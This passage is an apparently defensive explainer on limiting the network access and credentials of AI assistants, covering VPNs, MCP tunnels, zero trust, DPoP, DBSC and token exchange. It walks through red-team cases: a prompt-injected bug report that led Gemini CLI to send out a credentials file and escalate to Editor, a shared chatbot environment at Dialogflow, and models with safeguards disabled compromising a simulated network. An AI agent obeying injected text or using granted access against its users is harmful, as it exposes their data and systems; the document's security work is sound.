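Ana's Gmail grant covers only Gmail, so a thief who steals the token can use it to read her mail but not to open her company's payroll database. Many companies keep databases, file servers and wikis on an internal network that computers on the public internet cannot contact. An assistant that answers questions from the internal wiki needs access to that network, and anyone who takes control of the assistant may get the same access.

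### What a network grant adds

An account grant lets an application take specified actions in a named service. A network grant lets one machine open connections to others, each of which then applies its own rules. Companies usually grant network access through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that puts a laptop at home on the company's network as if it were in the office.

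An intruder on the network can see which systems exist, try stolen passwords on them, and exploit flaws that the company left unpatched because outsiders could not reach them. If the payroll database requires a password, the intruder still has to find one. Network access comes with no list of permissions that Ana or anyone else could review. It covers whatever is on the network at the time, including a test server that a colleague set up that morning.

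Going from one compromised account or system to others is called lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), explains that organizations have traditionally defended the edge of the network and given people who got past it access to a broad collection of systems. It says this has made lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. It compares the inside of such a network to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they passed the same checkpoint.

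### Three ways to reach the wiki

Ana's company can give her assistant access to the wiki in three ways, which differ in which systems an attacker could reach after taking over the assistant.

| Arrangement | What the attacker could contact | Remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on Ana's laptop, connected to the VPN | Every internal system open to her laptop, and the internet | Each system's own login |
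| Assistant in the vendor's cloud, with a tunnel | The internal MCP servers that the company has listed | Those servers' logins, if the company requires them |
| Assistant connected through a gateway to the wiki | The wiki | The gateway's rules and Ana's own rights in the wiki |

The VPN on Ana's laptop usually carries traffic from every program, so the company's network logs show her laptop and login whether she or the assistant opened a connection. How easily an attacker could exploit that connection depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can run commands, as coding agents can, the attacker might need only a misleading email. If it can only search and write drafts, the attacker would also need a flaw that lets them run their own code. The laptop probably also holds saved passwords and signed-in browser sessions. Companies may still prefer this arrangement because they already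 have a VPN and their older systems work with it unchanged.

A vendor's cloud normally can't reach the internal network, because the company's firewall rejects connections from outside. The company could join the two networks, but that would give the vendor's machines much the same access as the laptop has. Anthropic offers a narrower connection, a tunnel that carries only requests to MCP servers.

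1. The company runs two small programs on a machine inside its network. One opens a connection outward, through Cloudflare, and keeps it open.
2. An administrator lists the internal MCP servers that Claude may use and gives each one a name.
3. When Ana asks about the travel policy, Claude sends a request to one of those names, and it travels back along the open connection.
4. The second program decrypts the request, checks that the destination has a private network address, and passes it to the right server.

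By default, the address check accepts all standard private network ranges, so it blocks few addresses inside the company. The list of names is the more important limit, because an attacker who controls the assistant cannot send a request to the payroll database if no name on the list leads to it.

Anthropic's tunnel does not log in to the MCP servers, so Anthropic tells companies to require OAuth on each one. A company that skips this step because the servers are internal removes the main obstacle an attacker would face after the tunnel. The tunnel's addresses accept connections only from Claude, which keeps strangers out, but a thief with Ana's Claude session could probably search the wiki without using the VPN or a laptop the company recognizes.

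Anthropic warns that someone with the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could pose as the company's end of the connection and read Claude's requests, including any OAuth tokens in them. Anthropic still labels the feature a research preview and offers it to Enterprise customers on request.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar design, in which a program inside the company's network repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests. The company chooses which organizations and ChatGPT workspaces may use the tunnel. The program can also call internal web services that have no MCP server, but it is limited to the targets and methods the company has configured.

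With either tunnel, an attacker's access also depends on what the listed servers can do. A server that only searches the wiki lets the attacker do only that, while one that fetches any internal address it receives would restore much of the network access the list was supposed to block. OpenAI lets companies run the tunnel program beside the MCP server or on a separate machine. If the machine running it can contact the whole network, an intruder who breaks into that machine can too.

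In the third arrangement, a gateway in front of the wiki receives every request and decides whether to pass it on. The assistant never joins the network. Rose and colleagues note that this design needs no extra software on the user's device, but that the gateway therefore learns little about it. Attackers can also find the gateway and try to break in or overload it. A company may put one gateway in front of a group of older systems that cannot each have their own. The gateway may then be unable to protect each system separately, and users may see systems they have no right to open.

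A company can combine a tunnel with a gateway. Runlayer, which sells gateways for MCP, documents a setup in which Anthropic's tunnel carries requests only as far as the gateway. The gateway then checks authentication and permissions and keeps a log.

### From the first system to the next

An attacker who starts with access to the wiki may still get further by finding credentials there. Employees leave passwords and keys in mail, shared documents and program settings, and an assistant built to search these can find a password as easily as it finds the travel policy. Whoever stole Drift's tokens looked for such secrets, and secrets like these may also have helped the attacker get from Context.ai into Vercel.

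Attackers can also use an agent to reach systems that accept any connection from inside the network. Developers may leave a test server or dashboard without a proper login because they expect only colleagues to find it. An agent on the VPN has the same access to these systems as a colleague, even when it is following an attacker's instructions.

Agents that share an identity give attackers another route. If ten assistants use one service account, an attacker who controls any of them has every permission that any of the ten needs. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) cites a Hugging Face evaluation as evidence that agents can combine credentials and tools to get beyond their direct permissions. Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020. They warned that an attacker might trick an automated tool that manages network security into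 acting on the attacker's behalf, and that the tool might log in with only an API key where a person would need a second factor.

### From a bug report to a cloud project

Google used Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on the agent's public GitHub page. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August 2026, describes how a stranger could have used such a report to gain control of a Google Cloud project, the unit Google uses to group a customer's machines, data and accounts.

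1. The agent reads a bug report that contains a prompt injection.
2. Google had meant to limit the agent to printing text and reading files. But the current version of Gemini CLI no longer recognized the name of the setting that imposed this limit, so the agent could run any command.
3. The agent sends the attacker a file from its machine that can be used to obtain Google Cloud credentials.
4. The attacker uses these credentials to sign in as the agent's service account.
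5. That account can impersonate every other service account in the project, including one with the Editor role, which has broad power to change what the project contains.

The file contained no permanent key, because the agent used a form of workload identity. GitHub stopped accepting the file's credentials when the job ended, but an attacker who acted during the job could use them.

Pillar demonstrated the full attack in its own copy of Google's setup, after relaxing the model's instructions so that the model would reliably attempt the command. The test shows that the permissions were enough to gain Editor access, but not how often Google's agent would have obeyed such a report. When Pillar's researcher instead asked the agent to print the credentials, the model stopped after about 900 characters. Pillar, which sells products for securing agents, argues that a determined attacker could practice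 on a copy until something worked. Radware's repeated attempts against ChatGPT support that argument.

Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting these reports, so an attacker would have gained control of very little. But the excessive permission in the last step came from a setup script that Google offered to anyone who wanted to run Gemini CLI this way. Other companies may have used the same script in projects that contained more.

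Pillar reported the problem on June 11, 2026, and by June 17 Google had introduced the main fixes. Google tightened the limits on the agent's tools, blocked the agent from reading the credentials file, and changed the script so that it no longer grants the permission across a whole project. Correcting the script does not remove permissions that earlier versions granted, so companies that used it should check their projects for them.

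### One edit permission, several agents

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots, and developers can add their own code to them. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that, within a project, all the chatbots with custom code ran it in one shared environment managed by Google. Someone with permission to edit a single chatbot could use it to alter the environment and so affect the others. They could then read customers' conversations or make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords.

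This attack requires more access than Pillar's, because a stranger can't edit a company's chatbot. The attacker would have to be a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. But an administrator who granted the permission for one chatbot had little reason to expect it to affect the others. Customers could not see the shared environment, and Google's logs did not record the change.

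Varonis, a data security company, says in one place that an attacker could control every agent in the project, but its technical description supports this only for agents that used the code feature. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports more cautiously that an attacker could interfere with other chatbots in some cases. Varonis told Google about the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis knows of no attacks that used the flaw before then.

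A related problem affected Vertex AI, another Google platform for running agents. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker who compromised one agent's service identity could access data elsewhere in the project, because Google gave that identity broad permissions by default. Google revised its documentation in response.

In these findings, the researchers moved through permissions and shared software rather than a VPN. A company that watches only for suspicious connections between its own machines could therefore miss such an attack.

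There is no known public case of an attacker taking over a user's agent and using its VPN access to enter a company's network, although such a case would be hard to recognize in the network logs. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers ran their own autonomous agents to automate break-ins across several platforms. Those agents did not rely on a user's access.

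The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is the main alternative to trusting everything inside the network. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of ideas for deciding accurately whether to allow each request, and for granting the least privilege necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A request from Ana's desk must meet the same requirements as one from a café. If her assistant asks for a wiki page, the process is roughly as follows.

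1. A checkpoint in front of the wiki stops the request.
2. A policy engine decides whether to allow it. It can consider the user, the application, the state of the device, the time and earlier behavior.
3. If it approves, the system opens a path to the wiki. This approval does not extend to the payroll database.
4. The system can require a new login or close the path later, for example when the session times out or the assistant starts behaving unusually.

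The gateway in front of the wiki can serve as this checkpoint. Security companies sell this kind of per-application access as a replacement for VPNs, usually called zero-trust network access.

But if the company's rules consider only Ana's identity and her laptop, her assistant can still open every application she can. Rose and colleagues define the party making a request as a combination of user, application and device, so a company could write stricter rules for the assistant than for Ana. To apply them, the checkpoint must distinguish the assistant from Ana, which it cannot do if the assistant works through her signed-in browser.

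Zero trust also doesn't prevent the misuse of access that the rules allow. In an example from Rose and colleagues, an attacker with a personnel employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. A misled assistant may likewise be able to misuse the access it has been granted.

The policy engine might detect that the assistant's requests have changed. Rose and colleagues distinguish systems that evaluate each request separately from those that also consider recent history. Evaluating requests separately is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the user's normal permissions. A system that considers history is more likely to catch such an attack, if the company knows what normal use looks like. Normal use is harder to establish for an assistant than for a person, because an assistant may search 200 documents for one question and two for the next.

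Rose and colleagues also say that zero trust prevents compromised accounts from moving laterally through the network. It does keep a compromised account out of systems that the account has no right to use. But if Ana's assistant finds a database administrator's password in an old email, the attacker can try to log in as the administrator. Requiring a recognized device as well as the password would make that harder.

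The case for zero trust rests mostly on this reasoning. The NIST guide does not measure how many break-ins zero trust prevents, and it lists attackers' response to zero trust as a subject for future research. According to the guide, most organizations will probably combine zero trust with older defenses for an indefinite period, because they cannot replace everything at once. A company introducing assistants could start by applying zero trust to the systems it connects to them.

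### Segments and separate projects

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. Rose and colleagues describe a fine-grained version called micro-segmentation, in which a gateway or firewall protects each system or small group of related systems. Ana's company could put the machine that runs the tunnel in a segment where the only internal system it can contact is the wiki's MCP server. An intruder on that machine could not connect to the payroll database to try a password.

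The rules need regular maintenance because an assistant that gains a new tool may need a new connection. Rose and colleagues consider simple firewalls a very poor choice for this work because they are costly to administer and hard to change quickly. An employee waiting for a connection may also press for a broad rule that nobody later narrows.

Network segments would have done little against the last steps of Pillar's attack, in which the attacker used valid credentials to impersonate another account. Separate cloud projects are a better boundary against those steps. The permission that Pillar exploited applied to only one project, and Google had put nothing else in it. The shared environment that Varonis found also served only one project. A company that kept its public chatbot and its payroll agent in separate projects would therefore have limited the damage in both cases, provided no account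 had rights in both projects.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can also restrict where an agent's machine may send data. If the agent needs only the model provider and the wiki, the firewall can block every other destination. In Pillar's test, such a rule would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials file to the researchers' server.

But an agent may have other ways to send information out. In Pillar's earlier attempt, the 900 characters that the model printed appeared in the job's log, and a firewall rule against unknown servers would not have prevented that. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore work best together with limits on the agent's tools.

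Network restrictions also have to apply where the agent's code runs. Google's VPC Service Controls keep data within a boundary the customer chooses, but Varonis found that the code in Dialogflow chatbots ran outside that boundary, in an environment with unrestricted internet access. Customers who had set up the control correctly could still have lost data. A company that buys an agent service should ask the provider where the code runs and whose traffic rules apply there, since it can't inspect the provider's environment.

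The tunnels from Anthropic and OpenAI are "outbound-only", meaning that the company's side opens the connection, so its firewall does not have to accept connections from outside. Requests still come in and wiki pages still go out over that connection, so being outbound-only is not a limit of this kind.

### Isolated machines

Running the assistant on a separate machine keeps it away from the files, saved passwords and browser sessions on Ana's laptop. The machine can be a physical computer, a virtual machine or a container, which is a compartment for one program on a shared computer. Rose and colleagues describe a similar setup for ordinary applications, where approved programs run in compartments and the checkpoint refuses requests from anything else on the device. Their design is mainly meant to protect the programs from malware on the laptop, but a company using an agent also wants to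 protect the laptop from the agent.

Isolation helps only if the compartment contains little that an attacker could use. Google's agent ran on a separate machine from its developers' own, but that machine also held the credentials file. In Dialogflow, several chatbots shared a compartment, and code inside it could overwrite system files and obtain access tokens from an internal Google service. A safer compartment would hold one agent, prevent it from changing system files, and contain only the credentials its task requires.

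The company has to keep these compartments updated, and Rose and colleagues warn that securing each one may take more work than monitoring the devices. Ana also loses some convenience, because an assistant on another machine can't open a file on her desktop unless she shares it. This matters little if the assistant only searches the wiki. But if it edits her local files all day, the company may have to give it a shared folder, and an attacker could again reach anything Ana puts there.

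## What makes a stolen token or session useless to a thief?

A service can stop a thief from using a copied token or cookie on another computer by also requiring the sender to prove it holds a private key that stays with the rightful user. A token that works only with such a key is called a sender-constrained token. Other defenses shorten the time a copy works or keep the credential away from the agent.

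### Signing every request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, adds sender-constrained tokens to OAuth. For an assistant installed on Ana's laptop, it works as follows.

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, ideally in storage that can use the key but not export it.
2. When it exchanges its authorization code for tokens, it attaches a proof. This is a short signed message with the public key, the method and address of the request, the time, and a unique identifier.
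3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the access token to the public key, for example by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key in the token. It ties the refresh token to the same key.
4. For each request to the mail service, the assistant signs a new proof, which now also contains a hash of the access token.
5. The mail service checks that the proof is recent, that it matches this request and this token, and that its key is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

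A thief with only the token can't sign a proof. A thief who also copies a proof gains little, because it works only for the same method and address, and Fett and colleagues want services to accept it for no more than seconds or minutes. A service can also record each proof's identifier and reject a second use, although this is difficult when it runs on many servers that don't share records. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so someone who intercepted a proof for sending mail might be able to attach it to a different message, but the encrypted connection normally prevents interception.

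An attacker who briefly controls the assistant could have it sign proofs dated in the future and copy them for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service recently issued. Even without this requirement, a proof prepared for the mail service stops working when its access token expires.

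DPoP gives less protection when the assistant runs on its vendor's server. In that case the authorization server does not tie the refresh token to the DPoP key, because the vendor must already authenticate to use the token. If the vendor authenticates with a client secret, an intruder who copies the secret and the refresh token can create a new key pair and obtain access tokens tied to it. The vendor can prevent this by authenticating with a private key kept in secure hardware, where an intruder cannot copy it.

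DPoP protects an access token only if the mail service also supports it. Fett and colleagues expect a service without DPoP support to accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, so a thief could use it there without the key. For an assistant on Ana's laptop, the authorization server can tie only the refresh token to the key and issue ordinary access tokens. This protects the longer-lived credential without changing the mail service.

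### Certificates

An older standard, RFC 8705, ties the token to a certificate. When the vendor's server opens the encrypted connection, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The mail service then checks the certificate against a hash linked to the token. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that building the check into the connection can protect against altered or repeated requests more strongly than DPoP does. The vendor can also use the certificate in place of its client secret, whereas DPoP does not authenticate the application.

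But browsers handle such certificates so awkwardly that Fett and colleagues rule them out for applications that run inside a web page. If an intermediary decrypts traffic in front of a company's service, it also has to pass on the certificate details. Certificates are therefore better suited to a vendor's servers, and DPoP to an assistant on Ana's laptop.

### Tying a browser session to a device

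DPoP protects OAuth tokens but not the session cookies in Ana's browser. *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* (Weeden and Ho, 2025) pairs DPoP with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which protect cookies. *Understanding Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Lock, 2026) describes how DBSC protects them.

1. When Ana logs in, the site's response includes an offer to use DBSC. A browser that doesn't support it ignores the offer and uses an ordinary cookie.
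2. Chrome creates a key pair for this session and sends the site the public key.
3. The site switches the session to a short-lived cookie.
4. When that cookie expires, Chrome holds back Ana's next request and signs a challenge from the site with the private key. The site checks the signature and issues a new cookie.

Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that a thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it.

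Chrome keeps the private key in a security chip (the Trusted Platform Module on Windows, the Secure Enclave on Macs), which signs with the key but does not release it. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue that hardware is necessary because software cannot reliably stop sophisticated malware from reading the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies. They work on Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) at Google, and report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but they give no figure and don't explain how they measured it.

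If Ana is already signed in to Google, malware on her laptop could use single sign-on to start a session at another site, with a key that the malware created and can copy. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), proposes that the second site accept only the key from the original login. Google was still developing this in April 2026.

The web standards body's architecture reviewers also objected to the design, according to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026). They expected it to be easy for Google's current partners to adopt but hard to adapt later, and they particularly disliked that the browser, not the site, starts each renewal. A Google engineer replied that the alternative would mean much more work for ordinary sites, because most are built on other people's software.

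### Who supports it?

In late 2026, Ana's Google session has this protection if she uses Chrome on Windows. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that it was on by default for company accounts and available for personal ones. Google has been rolling it out gradually to Chrome on macOS since version 147, but Helme found in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google was withholding it from some users as a control group. Firefox and Safari do not support it. Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev* says only Chrome supports it, but Corbado, a login software company, reports that Microsoft's Edge lists it in version 147.

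Few sites outside Google are known to use Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since September 1, 2026. Three weeks later, it protected 67.7% of the site's active sessions (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Most Report URI users are security professionals and developers, so other sites may see different results. Vercel began introducing DBSC for its own logins in November (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). Microsoft has added experimental support to its web framework (Lock, 2026, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core*).

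Google's support does not cover Ana's Claude or ChatGPT session, which Anthropic or OpenAI would have to protect at its own login. An agent that uses a browser on its vendor's machine may not benefit either, because that machine may lack a security chip.

A site can also lose the protection without noticing. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* reports that two of the faults found at Report URI turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work. Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that when a renewal fails, Chrome falls back to any long-lived cookie the site has left in place. A thief could copy and use that cookie.

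### Shorter lifetimes and refresh-token rotation

Most of the JSON web tokens (a common token format) in the stolen data that Okta examined were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, so they would usually have expired before a buyer received them. But malware can also copy refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens.

Refresh-token rotation can reveal the theft of a refresh token. Each time the assistant uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and cancels the old one, but keeps a record of it. Hardt's 2012 OAuth standard describes this method.

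Suppose Ana's assistant refreshes its access every hour, and a thief copies its refresh token at 9:20. If the thief uses the copy at 9:30, the server cancels it and gives the thief a new one. At 10:00 the assistant presents the canceled token, which shows that two parties have held it. If the thief waits until after 10:00, it is the thief who presents the canceled token. Either way, the server can't distinguish the thief from the assistant, so it cancels the current refresh token too, and Ana has to connect her mailbox again.

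The reuse alarm goes off only if both the thief and the assistant use the token. If Ana's assistant is idle during her two-week vacation, a thief can keep refreshing the token the whole time without setting off the alarm. False alarms are also possible. If the connection drops before the assistant receives a new token, the assistant may try the old one again. Some servers therefore accept the old token for a short grace period, during which a thief can use it too. Microsoft leaves old refresh tokens valid, so reuse alone would not reveal a thief there.

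### How long would a thief have?

In this example, a thief copies a credential for Ana's mailbox at a random moment, starts using it immediately, and can download five messages a second. Her company takes 12 days to discover the theft and revoke her assistant's access, which is how long it took with Drift's Salesforce tokens.

| What the thief copies | Longest access | Most messages downloaded |
|---|---|---|
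| A token valid until revoked | 12 days | The whole mailbox, and new mail as it arrives |
| A one-hour access token | 1 hour | 18,000 |
| A one-hour access token, with the refresh token and client secret | 12 days | The whole mailbox, and new mail as it arrives |
| A ten-minute token tied to a key with DPoP, without the key | None | None |
| A ten-minute cookie under DBSC, without the key | 10 minutes | 3,000 |

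On average, a thief would have 30 minutes to use a stolen one-hour credential, or five minutes to use a ten-minute one, because part of the credential's life has already passed when the thief copies it.

Cutting the token's life to an hour reduces the thief's access from 288 hours to one, but in that hour the thief could still copy 18,000 messages, which may be most of Ana's mailbox. Short lifetimes protect better against weeks of spying than against a quick bulk download. Even ten minutes can be enough for an automated attacker, as the five-minute key vault intrusion showed. With DPoP, a copied token is useless without the assistant's private key. The ten-minute lifetime is a second precaution that limits how long a thief could use proofs the assistant had signed in advance.

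### Credential brokers

A credential broker stores tokens and calls services on an agent's behalf. When Ana asks her assistant to find a message, the model requests a mail search. The broker uses Ana's token to send the request to Gmail and returns only the result. The token is never shown to the model, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it.

Arcade, which sells a broker, retrieves a user's token only when that user invokes a tool. It can also check that the person who approves a connection is the one who started it, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a user's approval with a phishing link.

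The main objection to using a broker is that it holds many people's tokens, which makes it an attractive target, as the break-ins at Context.ai and Composio showed. Arcade compares the Context.ai theft to incidents at the developer services Heroku and Travis CI in 2022 and CircleCI in 2023, so the problem is older than AI agents. But it points out that agents request broader access than most single-purpose tools, which makes their tokens more valuable.

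Encrypting the tokens does not guarantee their safety, because the broker has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the running system may be able to do the same. Arcade argues that since the thief could use Context.ai's tokens, either the tokens were not encrypted or the thief could get the decryption key.

Arcade is inconsistent about how well its product would withstand a break-in. It says that a breach affecting one customer "cannot cascade across the runtime", but elsewhere concedes that its design "does not make the control plane invincible". The second statement is more credible, because an intruder in a shared control plane might reach every customer it serves. A company can run the broker on its own servers so that a break-in at the vendor or another customer does not expose its tokens, but it then has to secure the broker itself.

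A broker is still safer than leaving keys in plain text files beside each agent, where infostealers look for them. A broker could also hold sender-constrained tokens and keep their private keys in secure hardware. A thief who copied its database then couldn't use the tokens elsewhere, provided the services checked that the sender held the matching private key.

### Would these designs have stopped the known thefts?

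Most of the known thefts had at least one step that one of these designs could have blocked.

| Theft | Step that would have failed | Design | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude sessions | Using the copied cookie on the thief's computer for long | DBSC | No malware on the user's computer at login |
| METR's API key | Getting the key from the agent | Broker | The agent had no other way to read the key |
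| Drift's tokens | Exporting data with the tokens from outside | DPoP or certificates | Salesforce and Google checked the key, and the thief could not copy it |
| Context.ai's tokens | Entering Vercel's Google Workspace | DPoP or certificates | Google checked the key, and the thief could not copy it |
| Application secrets on GitHub | Signing in as the application | Certificate instead of a secret | The private key never left secure hardware |

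Sender-constrained tokens could have made a large difference in the Context.ai case. An intruder inside Context.ai's systems could still have used the keys, but the stolen tokens would have stopped working when the company closed the environment in March, weeks before anyone knew about the theft. Refresh-token rotation probably wouldn't have revealed the theft after the closure, because Context.ai was no longer using its own copies. DBSC covers browser sessions, so it wouldn't have protected the stolen Google token either.

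A broker would have kept the attacker from getting METR's key. The attacker could still have used METR's credits through the open dashboard, but only for the few days before METR closed it, rather than the three weeks they had with the key.

The designs would have offered less protection for the environment variables stolen from Vercel's and Railway's customers, because the passwords and API keys in them work for anyone who has them. Customers could have put a broker in front of some of the services that accept those credentials, but the broker would have needed the same credentials.

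DPoP alone would not have helped with the secrets on GitHub, because a thief with a client secret can supply a new key and request a token tied to it. Nor would it stop device-code phishing, where the provider issues the tokens directly to the attacker's device. Tying those tokens to that device's key would prevent other thieves from using them, but the attacker still could.

One DPoP option could have limited the flaw in the MCP Python SDK. The assistant can identify its public key when it first sends Ana to log in, and the authorization server then accepts the resulting code only with proof that the sender holds the matching private key. An attacker who received the code, the client secret and the PKCE proof would still lack that private key. This works only if the original login request reaches the real authorization server unaltered, and it does not help applications that log in under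 their own identity.

### Malware that stays on the device

DPoP and DBSC prevent a thief from using a copied credential on another machine, but not from using it on Ana's own laptop. W3C warns that any program running under her account can probably still request a signature from the security chip. Malware can therefore act in her session for as long as it stays on the laptop. DBSC's designers still expect a benefit, because malware that has to work on her laptop is easier to detect than a thief using a copied cookie elsewhere.

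Malware that is already on Ana's laptop when she logs in can tie the new session to a key that the attacker controls. The attacker can then keep using the session from another computer, even after Ana has cleaned her laptop. Anthropic's advice in August to remove the malware before changing passwords therefore still applies with DBSC, and Ana should also wait until the laptop is clean before logging in again.

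A misled agent is a problem even on a laptop that hasn't been compromised. If a stranger persuades Ana's assistant by email to forward a contract, the assistant signs the request with the correct key, and a broker would send the message unless it had a rule against it.

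## How can an agent's authority be limited to one user, one service and one task?

Tying a token to a key controls who can use it but does not reduce what it permits. If Ana's assistant holds a token for her whole mailbox, an email that misleads the assistant puts all of it at risk. A company can limit the damage by giving the assistant a narrower token for each job. Existing standards can restrict a token to one user and one service. Restricting it to one task is harder, because a person or program first has to work out what the task requires.

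### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange, the OAuth standard that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose Ana's company runs its own mail service and an authorization server that supports this standard. Ana asks her assistant to summarize the messages from her suppliers.

1. The assistant already has a token that represents Ana, which it received when she logged in, and another that represents the assistant itself.
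2. It sends both to the authorization server, with the name of the mail service and a request for permission to read mail.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Ana. Her token can include a field called may_act, which identifies a program that is allowed to do so.
4. The server issues a new token. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token is valid for one minute.
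5. The assistant attaches the new token to its request to the mail service.

If the assistant sent only Ana's token in the second step, it could get only a token that made it look like Ana, not a delegation token. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't require programs to authenticate, anyone who has stolen a token could trade it for others.

The new token might contain the following fields. The values are invented.

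| Field | Value | What the mail service checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | company-login | The company's authorization server issued and signed the token |
| sub (subject) | ana | Ana has a right to the messages |
| act (actor) | mail-assistant | This assistant may act for her |
| aud (audience) | company-mail | The token is for this mail service |
| scope | mail.read | The request only reads mail |
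| exp (expiry) | 10:01 | The token has not expired |

If the assistant tries to send a message with this token, the mail service refuses because the scope check fails. If a thief copies the token and tries it at 10:02, the expiry check fails. But until 10:01, the token gives access to every message Ana can read, not just those from suppliers.

Exchanging Ana's original token for a narrower one does not cancel the original. An intruder who finds the original in the assistant's storage may still be able to use it or exchange it for more tokens. The exchange therefore helps most when a broker keeps the original and gives the assistant only narrow tokens. Canceling the original doesn't automatically cancel the tokens issued from it, although this matters little when they last only a minute.

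An assistant can also weaken the limit by requesting one token for several services, because each scope in the token applies to every service. For example, an assistant that needs to read mail and write to the wiki might request a single token with "read" and "write" scopes for both services. That token would also let it write mail. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Keeping a token at one service

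The audience field matters when several services trust the same authorization server. Suppose an intruder takes over the company's expenses tool and collects the tokens that employees' assistants send to it. Without an audience field, the intruder could try those tokens at the mail service, which trusts the same server. If the tokens name the expenses tool as their audience, the mail service will reject them, provided it checks the field. The intruder can still use them at the expenses tool.

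*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) gives applications a standard way to name the intended service when they request a token. The July 28 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires MCP clients to use this standard to identify the MCP server, both when they send the user to log in and when they request the token. The server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on the client's token.

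The MCP server in front of the company wiki therefore can't forward the assistant's token to the wiki. It could instead use token exchange to get a new token for the wiki that still has Ana as the subject. Jones and colleagues describe how a service can trade the token it received for one that suits a system behind it. But token exchange isn't among the standards that MCP's authorization rules are based on, so developers have to choose their own method. Even a server that uses one API key for every employee complies with the rule against forwarding tokens.

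MCP clients must name the server they want a token for, even if the authorization server doesn't support this. An authorization server that ignores the name could issue a token that works at several services, and the client might not notice. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) proposes that the authorization server name the intended service in its reply, so that the client can confirm it.

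### Naming one folder or one recipient

Suppose Ana also wants the assistant to send the summary to her manager, Priya. An ordinary scope for sending mail covers every recipient. Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension also known as RFC 9396, let an application describe the access it needs in more detail. For this task, the description might look like this:

```json
[
  { "type": "mail_read", "folder": "Suppliers" },
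  { "type": "mail_send", "recipient": "priya" }
]
```

The mail service's developers decide which fields exist, so limits on folders and recipients work only if the developers have built in a way to enforce them. The table shows how each added limit reduces what a thief or the assistant itself could do with the token.

| Limits in the token | The most its holder could do |
|---|---|
| Reading and sending mail, with no audience | Read the whole mailbox, send its contents to anyone, and try the token at other services |
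| The same, for the mail service only | Read the whole mailbox and send its contents to anyone |
| Reading limited to the Suppliers folder | Send suppliers' messages to anyone |
| Sending also limited to Priya | Send suppliers' messages to Priya |

With the last token, a misleading email could still make the assistant send Priya a false summary, but it could not make the assistant mail a contract to a stranger.

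Such limits can get lost before they reach the token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system records this correctly but then issues a token with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token properly and still lets the agent write to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement that this system violates as a formula:

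α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of tokens and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those tokens and rules allow, and α translates this into the policy's terms. The result must fall within ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. In the example, the tokens and rules allow mail to anyone, but the policy permits mail to only one person, so the condition fails even though the token is valid. If the token can't carry the missing limits, another program has to check them before the request reaches the mail service.

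MCP's list of standards does not include rich authorization requests either. Developers of an MCP server can define their own narrow scopes and make the required scopes depend on the details of a request, but MCP has no common format for naming a folder or a recipient.

### Adding permissions during a task

MCP instead lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when it needs them.

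1. The assistant contacts an MCP server without a token, and the server replies with the scopes it requires.
2. The assistant requests those scopes. If the reply lists none, it requests every scope on the server's published list, which should contain only the minimum for basic use.
3. Ana later asks for something that needs more access, such as changing a file. The server refuses and lists the scopes for that operation.
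4. The assistant requests a new token with these scopes and all the scopes it requested before, then tries again.
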